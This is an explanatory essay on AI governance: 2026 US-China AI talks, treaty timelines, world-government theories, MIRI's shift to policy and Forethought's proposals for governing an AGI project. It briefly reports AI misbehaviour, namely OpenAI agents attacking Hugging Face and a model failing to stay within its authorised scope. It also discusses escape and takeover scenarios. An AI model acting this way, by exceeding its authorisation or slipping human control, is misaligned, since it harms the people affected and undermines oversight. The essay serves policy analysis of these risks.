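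China wants more international governance of AI than the United States does, but it insists on national sovereignty. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, that would help countries share the technology and coordinate their rules. President Xi Jinping has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Neither proposal would put a world authority above the Chinese government.

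Prominent Chinese experts do not want to slow down either. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are the systems that most worry people who fear losing control of AI.

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress with each other than through the UN. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held the first round in September during their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides.

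After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

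On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

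Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him adding that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. But VOA notes that no written statement from the summit includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

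The governments had scheduled their next dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. In December the Free Press Journal still described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

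The AI incidents of 2026 may have encouraged these talks, but they didn't start them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two months after the Beijing summit. China had also confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. The incident channel came after the attack and weeks of louder calls for regulation, but when Trump announced it, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Some American politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though this would be a national law.

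So far, the incidents have helped persuade two governments to warn each other about future ones, but neither has given anyone else the power to stop its AI projects.

### How long would an agreement take?

Even willing governments need time to negotiate. The table shows how long each agreement took to come into effect, counted from the start of formal talks or from the first official proposal or draft.

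| Agreement | Start | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations Covenant | January 1919 | January 1920 | 1 year |
| UN Charter | August 1944 | October 1945 | 1 year |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3½ years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4½ years |
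| Statute of the International Criminal Court | April 1995 | July 2002 | 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | December 1973 | November 1994 | 21 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | Not in force | More than 32 years |

Several of these dates understate how long it took to reach agreement, because diplomats often argue for years before formal talks begin. Ireland, for example, first raised the idea behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the UN in 1958.

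Forecasts of AGI vary even more. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that he expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable work on computers by 2027. The combined forecast of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 per cent date at 2060. The answers also depend heavily on the question. When the 2023 respondents were asked about the full automation of jobs instead of tasks, their 50 per cent date was 2116.

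If talks began in January 2027 and went as quickly as those on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an agreement would take effect in mid-2031, several years too late for Brundage's forecast but 16 years before the survey's 50 per cent date. At the speed of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would take effect in 2044. Dismissing most new global institutions as too slow is therefore reasonable for someone who expects AGI within a few years, but not for someone who expects it in the 2040s.

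A world government would probably take longer than any agreement in the table that has taken effect, because states would have to give up much more. European integration is the nearest modern example. France proposed pooling coal and steel production with West Germany in 1950, and the European Union was established 43 years later. Its members still have their own armies and can leave.

An agreement limited to the United States and China could be reached much faster. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty took effect that October. The negotiators could move quickly because their governments had already discussed a test ban for years, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened those governments the year before, and because the treaty left out underground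 tests, which were the hardest to detect.

An authority created after AGI might still be useful. If AI continued to improve gradually, it could restrain later, more dangerous systems. It would be too late only if the first AGI quickly led to a superintelligence that nobody could control, or gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

### What a crisis might change

The fastest agreements in the table, the League Covenant and the UN Charter, both followed world wars. Chatham House expects AI governance to follow a similar pattern, in which a lasting system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when governments clearly have more to lose from inaction than from cooperation.

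The history of the League and the UN supports this but also shows how little sovereignty governments may give up even after a disaster. The First World War killed roughly 20 million people, yet the League generally needed unanimity to act, and the US Senate kept the United States out. After a second war that killed at least 60 million, the Senate accepted the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2, but by then the great powers had secured a veto over any action against themselves.

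An AI crisis might also be less useful as a warning. The victors of 1945 could still build institutions after the war, but nobody could do so if AI systems permanently escaped human control. A useful warning would have to frighten the American and Chinese governments and still allow people to recover. The attack on Hugging Face was easily survivable, and it has not led either government to accept outside control.

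### Will the world unite eventually?

Over thousands of years, people have come to live in fewer and larger political units. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the world had about 600,000 independent communities in 1000 BC. It now has about 200 countries. Carneiro extrapolated the trend and suggested that a single world state might form around 2300.

But conquest produced much of that consolidation, and nuclear weapons have made conquering the strongest countries far more dangerous. The number of countries has also risen since the Second World War, as empires broke up. The UN began with 51 members and now has 193.

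Jebari and Adler offer a theoretical case that a "world system of governance" will eventually emerge. This is a set of global institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, has accepted authority to settle their disputes, and makes cooperation much easier. They argue that prominent writers in all three main schools of international relations expect something like it.

Realists, who emphasise states' concern for security, usually doubt that states will submit to a common power. Some changed their minds after the invention of nuclear weapons, because even a small country could now destroy a large one. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on the bomb. Daniel Deudney prefers a federal arrangement in which several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive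 weapons, while states would keep most other powers.

Constructivists explain international politics through ideas and identities. One of them, Alexander Wendt, argues that a world state is "inevitable" because people want others to recognise them as equals with an identity of their own. A dominant group can refuse to recognise a weaker one, but the weaker group will keep struggling, and the dominant group gains little from the respect of people it despises. Recognition is therefore stable only when it is mutual. As states recognise one another, they fight for more limited aims and eventually cooperate against the few that still threaten the rest. But any state can abandon this arrangement, so Wendt thinks the struggle will continue until a world state guarantees recognition as a right. He guesses that this will take about 200 years.

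Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to bring countries together. Trade makes war more expensive. Robert Keohane argues that countries keep international institutions because maintaining them is easier than negotiating new ones. If democracies rarely fight each other, the spread of democracy should also give countries less reason to arm. Jebari and Adler describe the likely result as a union of states, similar to the European Union, in which war is virtually impossible.

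The agreement among these theories is less impressive than it first seems. Their supporters disagree among themselves, and Mearsheimer, a leading realist, rejects the conclusion. The outcomes also differ greatly. Wendt's world state could close a dangerous data centre by force, whereas a looser union might prevent war but be unable to make a reluctant member obey. Deudney's arrangement resembles a strong treaty on AI more than a world government.

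Jebari and Adler acknowledge the objection that such a system might come too late, but answer that recent trends suggest it will take centuries rather than millennia, if it comes at all. International trade, for example, grew from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But most of that increase came before 2008, and the newest institution they cite as evidence, the International Criminal Court, dates from 2002. The United States has since withdrawn from several international agreements and organisations, including the World Health Organization.

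Even their more optimistic timeline would leave a long period of danger. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk per century stayed the same until Wendt's world state arrived in 200 years, the chance of a catastrophe before then would be 1 − (5/6)², or about 31 per cent. The theories are therefore of little use to people who expect AGI within decades, even if a world state does eventually form.

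### Would a world government be competent?

Robin Hanson worries that governments work less well as they grow, a problem economists call diseconomies of scale. Each additional layer of officials delays or distorts some of the information that passes through it. If each layer preserved a hypothetical 95 per cent of the important information, 74 per cent would remain after six layers and 63 per cent after nine.

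Each voter would also have less influence. A member of the US House of Representatives has about 780,000 constituents, while a member of a 600-seat world parliament would have almost 14 million. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that many people would resist a world government and consider it illegitimate, which would make its work harder.

The evidence on size is mixed, though. Some of the best-governed countries are small, but so are many of the worst-governed. India has been a democracy for most of its independent history even though each member of its lower house represents more than 2.5 million people. A federal world government could leave most work to national and local officials, and an authority that only regulated AI would not need many layers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world with a total staff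 of about 2,500.

Expertise and money might be more serious problems than size. Chatham House notes that regulators generally lack the computing power to test advanced models themselves and rely on what the developers tell them. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while Sam Altman has projected that a single future model could require $100 billion in capital to train. A world government could raise more money than the European Union, but it would compete with the same companies for the same experts.

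Tabarrok also objected that uniting countries does not remove their disagreements. Wars between states may become civil wars, revolutions or terrorism. China's Taiping civil war killed at least 20 million people in the nineteenth century, about as many as the First World War, and most wars since 1945 have taken place inside countries. A world government would rule a more varied population than any existing state, and a region that rebelled might begin its own AI project.

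Supporters of unification can reply that domestic politics is usually much less violent than war. Political parties in most democracies compete for power without killing each other, and well-designed constitutions make revolutions uncommon. Unification would be especially valuable if it ended preparations for nuclear war. Jebari and Adler point out that rival powers take reckless risks even in peacetime. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme with poor safety, and one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax in 1979.

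The same reply is weaker when the danger comes from competition between companies. Brian Tomasik observed that American states do not race one another to build weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, are racing to build advanced AI under one national government. The US government could legally restrain both companies but has mostly chosen not to. A world government would have the power to stop an AI race everywhere, but it would have to choose to use it, and it might value economic growth as much as national governments do.

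The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a world government would be much more concerned about extinction than national governments are. It would have reason to protect everyone rather than just one country's citizens, but the United States already contains about 4 per cent of humanity. Thorstad therefore estimates that a world government's incentive to prevent extinction would be only about 20 times as strong as the US government's, which he thinks is too little to reassure people who consider the risk high. Jebari and Adler answer that the main advantage of a world government would be removing the rivalry that makes countries take risks, rather than greater concern about extinction.

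How well a single government would work also depends on what it has to control. Many countries look after their forests fairly well, while fleets from different countries have badly overfished parts of the oceans. This may partly be because each forest is under a single authority, but forests are also easier to manage. A government can make one company responsible for each piece of forest, whereas fish move around, and even one country can find it hard to enforce catch limits. Supervising a few enormous data centres would be more like managing forests, while policing models on people's own computers would be more like managing fisheries.

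### Does calling it infeasible help to make it so?

Some of these obstacles would remain even if everyone wanted a world government. Negotiations take time, large organisations are hard to manage, and inspectors need a reliable way to find violations. Other obstacles exist partly because people expect them to. Suppose each of ten governments would join a union if it expected at least six others to join. With the same interests, all ten would join if they expected the others to join, and none would if they expected the others to stay out. In the second case, the people who predicted failure would be right.

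Countries have sometimes given up control over something important despite predictions that they never would. In 1950, only five years after the Second World War, France proposed a shared coal and steel authority to West Germany, and it was operating by 1952.

Technologists' pessimism can explain only a little of the current resistance to world government. Trump's opposition to global regulation doesn't come from AI researchers' doubts that it will happen, and China has its own reasons for keeping inspectors away from its models. What both countries have said and done gives good reason to think that neither will join a world government in the next few years. Whether they ever will depends on leaders, technologies and disasters that nobody can foresee.

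That forecast could do more harm by discouraging preparation. The delegates who wrote the League Covenant in 1919 worked from drafts that British and American officials had begun during the First World War, and the State Department was planning what became the UN years before the Second World War ended. If an AI disaster suddenly made governments willing to share power, they too would need plans for voting, inspections and limits on the new authority. People who are certain this will never happen have no reason to write those plans.

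## Why put technical alignment first, and does it avoid the need for a world government?

Many early writers on AI risk doubted that governments would cooperate in time, so they turned to technical alignment, a problem that a few good researchers might solve. If someone worked out how to build a superintelligence that cared about people, and built it before anyone built one that didn't, humanity might survive without a treaty or a world state. This plan works only if researchers find the method in time and the method is enough to keep people safe when nobody has authority over all the developers.

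### How many people have to cooperate?

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 collection. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must go along with them:

- A unanimous strategy fails disastrously if even one person or small group refuses.
- A majority strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the UN.
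- A local strategy needs enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

Yudkowsky considered strategies that require everyone's cooperation unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Strategies that require only a majority sometimes work, but they can take decades and depend on luck and a receptive public. History books make them look easier than they are, because they mostly record the movements that had an effect. Yudkowsky advised people not to start such a campaign unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it. He wrote that raising $100 million for a research project is hard, but vastly easier than changing the politics of the world.

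He applied the same test to the pace of technology. One laboratory can speed up a useful invention, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping it usually takes everyone. He therefore thought people should ask which technologies they can bring forward or delay, and in what order they want them. He wanted safe AI to come first because a friendly superintelligence could help with nearly every other danger, including molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. Nanotechnology would help little with the danger from AI. It might produce much faster computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe.

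Yudkowsky thought the right strategy depended on facts about AI that no vote could change.

| What AI turns out to be like | What would protect humanity |
|---|---|
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs can contain a few hostile ones | Majority action, such as laws that make researchers report their safety methods |
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and one friendly AI can hold off any number of hostile ones with the help of human institutions | An easy local effort |
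| The first AI to cross some threshold can destroy humanity if it is hostile, or protect humanity if it is friendly | A very difficult local effort that has to succeed on the first try |
| One hostile AI can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous restraint, which he considered impossible |

He thought the first AI to cross a threshold would most likely decide the outcome. The threshold might be the point at which self-improvement sustains itself, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces about 1,667 in total before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the process keeps growing, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. A very small difference between two AI systems could therefore decide which of them became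 superintelligent.

Even a close race might have only one winner. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI develops nanotechnology six hours before its rival and uses it to shut down the rival's research. Only one project would then need to make its AI friendly. He also thought that preparing for a sudden leap would do no harm if AI advanced slowly, because an AI designed to stay friendly through a leap in intelligence should stay friendly without one. If progress were slow, researchers could try to get most developers to use the same methods.

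Yudkowsky's classification overlooks that a world government would exist partly to stop the last few people who refuse to cooperate. Unanimous strategies fail because nobody can stop those people. He still had good reasons to prefer other strategies, since founding a world government would take a long campaign and the consent of the most powerful states. But his argument is about whether one could be created, and it doesn't show that one would be useless if it existed.

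If one hostile AI could destroy humanity and friendly AIs could not prevent it, alignment research would not be enough, and only an enforcer would offer much hope. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely and compared it to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up. He made the same objection to AI systems that deliberately stay below a fixed level of ability. Unless these systems can defeat more capable ones or keep people from building them, someone will eventually build a superintelligence.

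### Would a ban help the worst governments?

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the legal scholar John McGinnis reached a similar conclusion by considering the rivalry between states. He was replying to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to abandon the technologies that could lead to AI with general human abilities. McGinnis argued that if the United States gave them up, hostile governments would have more reason to develop them.

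McGinnis thought a global ban would be even harder to enforce than nuclear disarmament, because building a bomb takes large industrial facilities, whereas people could do AI research in a garage. Joy had suggested that scientists take something like the Hippocratic oath. McGinnis expected many to refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast, and he expected governments to stop others from keeping the oath because computing was so important for defence. Even scientists who wanted to keep the oath could not tell which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI decades later.

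McGinnis instead wanted the US government to fund research on friendly AI, meaning AI that would not decide by itself to harm people. He thought officials did not know enough to write rules for such a system, or even to define success clearly enough to offer a prize. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would instead choose projects to fund, much as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. McGinnis hoped that a friendly AI with a head start could help people guard against unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, seemed to him to want the government to stay out altogether.

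His point about garages is weaker now, because training the most advanced systems takes enormous data centres, which are much easier for inspectors to find. He also considered the fear of extinction exaggerated, partly because he thought an AI merely indifferent to people would be much easier to correct than a malevolent one. Yudkowsky thought indifference was enough to kill everyone, because a superintelligence might have another use for the atoms in people's bodies. If Yudkowsky is right, a modest grant programme is a very small response to the danger.

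The worry about hostile governments is still influential. In November 2026, Dario Amodei gave much the same reason for opposing a pause. But this worry applies to a ban that some states ignore. McGinnis explicitly assumed a world of competing sovereign states, and a world government with real power over all of them would leave no hostile state outside its control to benefit from a ban.

### What a small group does best

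One argument for putting technical alignment first is comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should do the work they are relatively best at. A few mathematicians can write a proof, and a small team with enough computing power can run an experiment, but neither group can found a state. This helps explain why about three-quarters of the people in AI safety were still doing technical work in 2022.

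The argument is about what individuals should do with their careers, not what the world needs. An alignment researcher may think a world authority is necessary and still leave the work of creating one to people with political skills. But if everyone who understands the danger does this, none of them will be working to create that authority.

A calculation shows when technical work deserves priority. If survival requires both a working alignment method and its use by every developer capable of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival is the chance of finding the method multiplied by the chance that all those developers use it. The figures below are invented.

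| Chance of finding a method in time | Chance that every developer uses it | Chance of survival | Gain from 10 more points on the method | Gain from 10 more points on its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 5 points | 2 points |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 2 points | 8 points |

When nobody knows how to align advanced AI, finding a method is worth more than persuading developers to use one. Persuasion and enforcement become more valuable as researchers get closer to a method. This assumes that raising the chance of finding a method by ten percentage points is as hard as raising the chance that developers use it by ten points, which small technical groups would dispute. It also assumes that every developer who could build dangerous AI has to use the method. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008, only one developer has to use it, and world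 politics matters much less.

Developers already know how to manage risk better than they currently do. The forum post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites scores from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Anthropic had the highest score, 35 per cent. A company that adopted every best practice already in use in the industry would score 59 per cent, so Anthropic could gain 24 points without new research. The remaining 41 points would require measures that no company had adopted, some of which may well need research. The scores depend on SaferAI's judgement of what good practice is.

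The post's other example comes from biology. Experts have long wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The measure is fairly cheap and appears in the US government's AI Action Plan, but the government had still not required it.

The heads of the largest AI companies can no longer say they are only good at engineering, because they brief the UN Security Council, help shape national laws, and control budgets far larger than the $100 million Yudkowsky had in mind.

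### Why Yudkowsky's institute turned to policy

In its earlier years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, did "research, education, and conferences", according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. The institute's researchers wanted a general theory of alignment that they could eventually apply to a superintelligence.

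By 2017 MIRI had a more modest plan for the first AGI. It expected a dangerous period in which people could build AGI but could not yet give it anything as complicated as humanity's values. Someone would have to end this period, perhaps with an AGI that performed one limited task safely. People could then take as long as they needed to settle the harder questions.

The theory did not mature before AI companies made rapid progress with large neural networks whose inner workings nobody fully understood. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. "We are not ready," he wrote, and he didn't expect people to become much readier in the foreseeable future. He wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he asked nuclear-armed allies to accept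 some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough unless governments halted the development of more capable systems. It has since drafted a treaty for such a halt.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy. His later position makes sense if he became much more pessimistic about the alternative. A political campaign with a 2 per cent chance of success looks hopeless beside a research project with a 20 per cent chance, but attractive if the project's chance falls to half a per cent. Advanced AI had also come to depend on large data centres and scarce chips, so a group of powerful states might be able to enforce a halt on everyone else.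 This would require the main powers to agree, but not every researcher in the world to cooperate.

MIRI's change of course is weaker evidence about alignment research in general, because the institute had worked mainly on theory and the failure of its approach doesn't show that experiments on real models will fail. Amodei believes such experiments could greatly reduce the danger within a year or two. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, once considered misalignment a really hard problem, but now thinks a list of known and fairly ordinary measures would remove much of the risk if developers adopted them. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard alignment is, but both think much now depends on what companies and governments are willing to do.

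### What happened to alignment in 2026

Progress in 2026 gave the optimists some support. In an August study, automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research) mitigated ten alignment failures. If such systems can do a large part of alignment research, a local strategy becomes cheaper and faster than Yudkowsky could have expected in 2008. But mitigating a failure doesn't necessarily eliminate it, and people already knew about these ten. A more capable system might have faults that it conceals or that nobody has thought to look for. People would also need a way to check the work of automated researchers that might themselves be misaligned.

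In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests caught the fault before release, but OpenAI, one of the richest and most experienced developers, had not made the model obey its limits well enough to release it. Two months earlier, a swarm of the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

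OpenAI also decided for itself whether to release the model. A company with poorer tests might not have noticed the problem, and one under more financial pressure might have released the model anyway. Developers can use better techniques to find out that a system is dangerous, but someone still has to be willing, or obliged, to act on the result.

### Whom would an aligned AI obey?

If researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend, a dictator could have a reliable AI too. Alignment removes the danger that an AI will disobey, but it also removes the chance that it will refuse a terrible order, unless its designers want it to refuse. Someone planning an AI-enabled coup would need that obedience.

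Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a friendly AI should try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. This would stop the programmers from imposing their current opinions on everyone else, but they would still have to decide whose wishes count, how to combine them and how much agreement is enough. An AI that needed 95 per cent agreement might do very little, while one that needed 51 per cent might override almost half of humanity. The founders of a world government would face the same questions, but they would at least have to argue about them in public.

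Many people may also own aligned AI systems with different aims. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates the danger with a cartoon of two self-driving cars. One threatens to tailgate the other until its passenger takes the wheel and pulls over. The second accuses the first of bluffing, and the first asks whether it wants to take that chance. Each car serves its own passenger, but together they endanger both passengers. Conitzer writes that intelligence combined with value alignment "still allows game-theoretic tragedies".

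Partial progress on alignment could even make a race between states more likely. In the earlier example, a world that survives is worth 100. Two states split that evenly if both race or both hold back, while a lone racer gets 80. The table starts with a risk of catastrophe high enough for two states that trusted each other to hold back, and then reduces that risk.

| Progress on alignment | Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | Lone racer's average result | What two trusting states do |
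|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 64% | 48 | Stay cautious and get 50 each |
| Risk halved | 20% | 32% | 64 | Race and get 34 each |
| Risk eliminated | 0% | 0% | 80 | Race and get 50 each |

In this model, halving the risk from racing makes racing the better choice for each state, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, and the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 32 per cent. Eliminating the risk makes the race harmless, but the model leaves out war.

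If the two states had distrusted each other and raced from the start, halving the risk would have raised each state's result from 18 to 34. Alignment research is therefore clearly useful once a race is under way. It could do harm if fear of losing control was the only thing keeping the states from racing. In that case, an authority or treaty that made them stay cautious would be worth 16 points to each.

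### A friendly superintelligence with no rival

Yudkowsky's plan for a first friendly AI avoids both the cars' problem and the race, because no second superintelligence would exist. The friendly AI would prevent anyone from building a hostile one, or protect humanity from it in some other way. To prevent one from being built, it would have to find dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stop them even if a government objected.

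An AI that could do this, and that nothing could threaten, would be what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. It would have the power over states that people fear in a world government, though it might use that power for only one purpose. Putting alignment first would then still produce a world authority, but without the diplomatic work of creating one. A laboratory would create it, and most of the people living under it would have no say.

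In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, the philosopher Torres (2019) openly accepts this conclusion. New technologies are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to cause harm, and some scholars want states to respond by watching their citizens much more closely. Torres replies that the same technologies weaken the state's ability to enforce the law, so surveillance by ordinary states will not be enough. Torres argues that the only plausible solution, at least from where humanity stands now, is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. Torres gives priority to the problem of controlling AI because solving it would make this new kind of world government possible.

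The argument depends on how much AI and other technologies favour attackers. If defenders benefit just as much, ordinary states may cope. Alignment researchers would also have to meet a very high standard, because a mistake in the supersingleton's design would affect everyone.

Some people propose a "night watchman" superintelligence that would do much less. The name comes from the night-watchman state of libertarian philosophy, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. The machine would prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. People would keep their own governments and make all other decisions themselves.

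A night watchman would need broad powers to carry out its narrow duties. It would have to monitor AI training everywhere and watch people closely enough to detect surprise attacks and plots to overthrow it. It would need more force than any army. It might also have to restrict space travel, because a colony beyond its reach could build a rival. Even if it never told anyone how to live, it might be impossible to remove if its designers had made a mistake.

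One suggested safeguard is to have several watchmen supervise one another. Another is to give each its own territory, so people could move to the one they preferred. This would restore some of the competition that a world government lacks, but one lax watchman might let somebody build an AI that threatened the others. The watchmen would then need a common rule and a way to enforce it, as states do now.

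### How the first AGI project could come to govern the world

A machine government might emerge without anyone designing it. Forethought warned in January 2026 that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if a large enough intelligence explosion followed. Alignment would not prevent this, because the project's governing board would probably decide what the AGI should do when its written principles were unclear, and when to change those principles.

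Such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly and claim the resources of space. It could also give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

A private company is the least likely to get that far. Its government starts with much more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government project is harder to stop, though other countries might threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking parts until it shared its models.

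Forethought draws six tentative conclusions about how such a project should work.

| What Forethought would prefer | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| A government leads the project, instead of a company | Nobody designed company boards to hold political power, and a chief executive might end up controlling the AGI alone |
| Several governments share control | If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it |
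| The members are democracies, instead of all countries | The United States is unlikely to accept global democracy, which might also increase the risk of authoritarian rule |
| The arrangement is temporary, with a fixed date for renegotiation | People will design better permanent institutions after more thought and with help from AGI |
| Each country has a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries are not greatly over-represented | A country cannot gain power by rapidly increasing its population, including its digital citizens |
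| Countries outside the project receive large benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty | Otherwise they may steal the models, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack |

Forethought argues for shared control by supposing that each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This calculation assumes that the leaders' choices are independent, which they may not be. If a war or panic had a 5 per cent chance of turning every member government authoritarian, the risk would be at least 5 per cent however many countries joined. One member might also seize the data centres on its own territory without the others' agreement.

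The preference for democracies is the most controversial. Forethought cites a survey of people in 24 countries, in which 64 per cent said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31 per cent in the eight countries it considers most likely to join an AGI project (the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia). The gap is large, but 31 per cent is still a substantial minority, and the survey did not include China. Respondents were also judging how to govern their own countries, and many might object to a foreign strongman who ruled the world.

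Forethought also thinks that including everyone would add fairly little to the variety of moral views represented in the project. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. Most of the beings affected, such as future people, animals and digital minds, would have no vote in either case. This may be a reasonable view of moral variety, but it leaves out fairness. The eight likely members have about 750 million people between them, so 91 per cent of humanity would have no vote over a project that might come to rule them.

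The satellite organisation Intelsat is a precedent for a temporary arrangement. It began in 1964 under interim agreements, and permanent ones replaced them in 1973. But Intelsat could not disarm its members, whereas a project with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its own expiry date and break its promises to outsiders. Both safeguards therefore need enforcement that the project cannot remove. Fixed votes have a different weakness. Forethought acknowledges that shares that were once fair could become very unfair if populations change greatly.

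Forethought claims only that the six preferences become more attractive if people take this route to world government seriously, not that they are best overall. Putting a government in charge might concentrate power further, because governments face fewer checks than companies do. A government might also be worse than a company at keeping AGI under control.

All six would have to be in place before the project succeeded. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that aligned superintelligence will solve some of the problems that rapid progress creates, but argues that agreements to share power are feasible only beforehand. In the earlier bargaining example, a leading country that considered the danger small would still, before the race, accept any share above 56 out of 100. Once it had won safely, it would already have 80 and would have no reason to accept less.

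## What do opponents of world government propose instead?

The first AGI project, or a friendly superintelligence with no rival, could end up with as much power as a world government. People who fear that much power in one place have proposed ways to stay safe while many states, companies and AI systems share power. Their proposals rely on law, defensive technology, threats of sabotage and shared ownership. Not all of these writers reject world government in principle, but none of their proposals requires one.

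### Law that AIs would need for themselves

Robin Hanson, who fears that a world government would decay without competitors, thinks people worry too much about what AIs will value. In 2009, after a workshop where most of the two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values, he replied that good law matters more than the robots' values.

Hanson compared the choice to picking a new country to live in. Someone forced to emigrate would look for friends, affordable goods, demand for their skills and safety from theft and violence. They probably wouldn't study how the residents answer surveys about their values. As long as AIs are not vastly more capable than people, he wants them to be productive and law-abiding, so that both sides can gain from trade. Once AIs are vastly more capable, people will have little to sell and will resemble retirees living on their savings, who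 mainly need their neighbours to respect property.

Hanson hopes that AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law will protect people. Even a small share of a very rich economy might then be enough. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humanity's share fell to 1 per cent, people would still have ten times as much as they have now.

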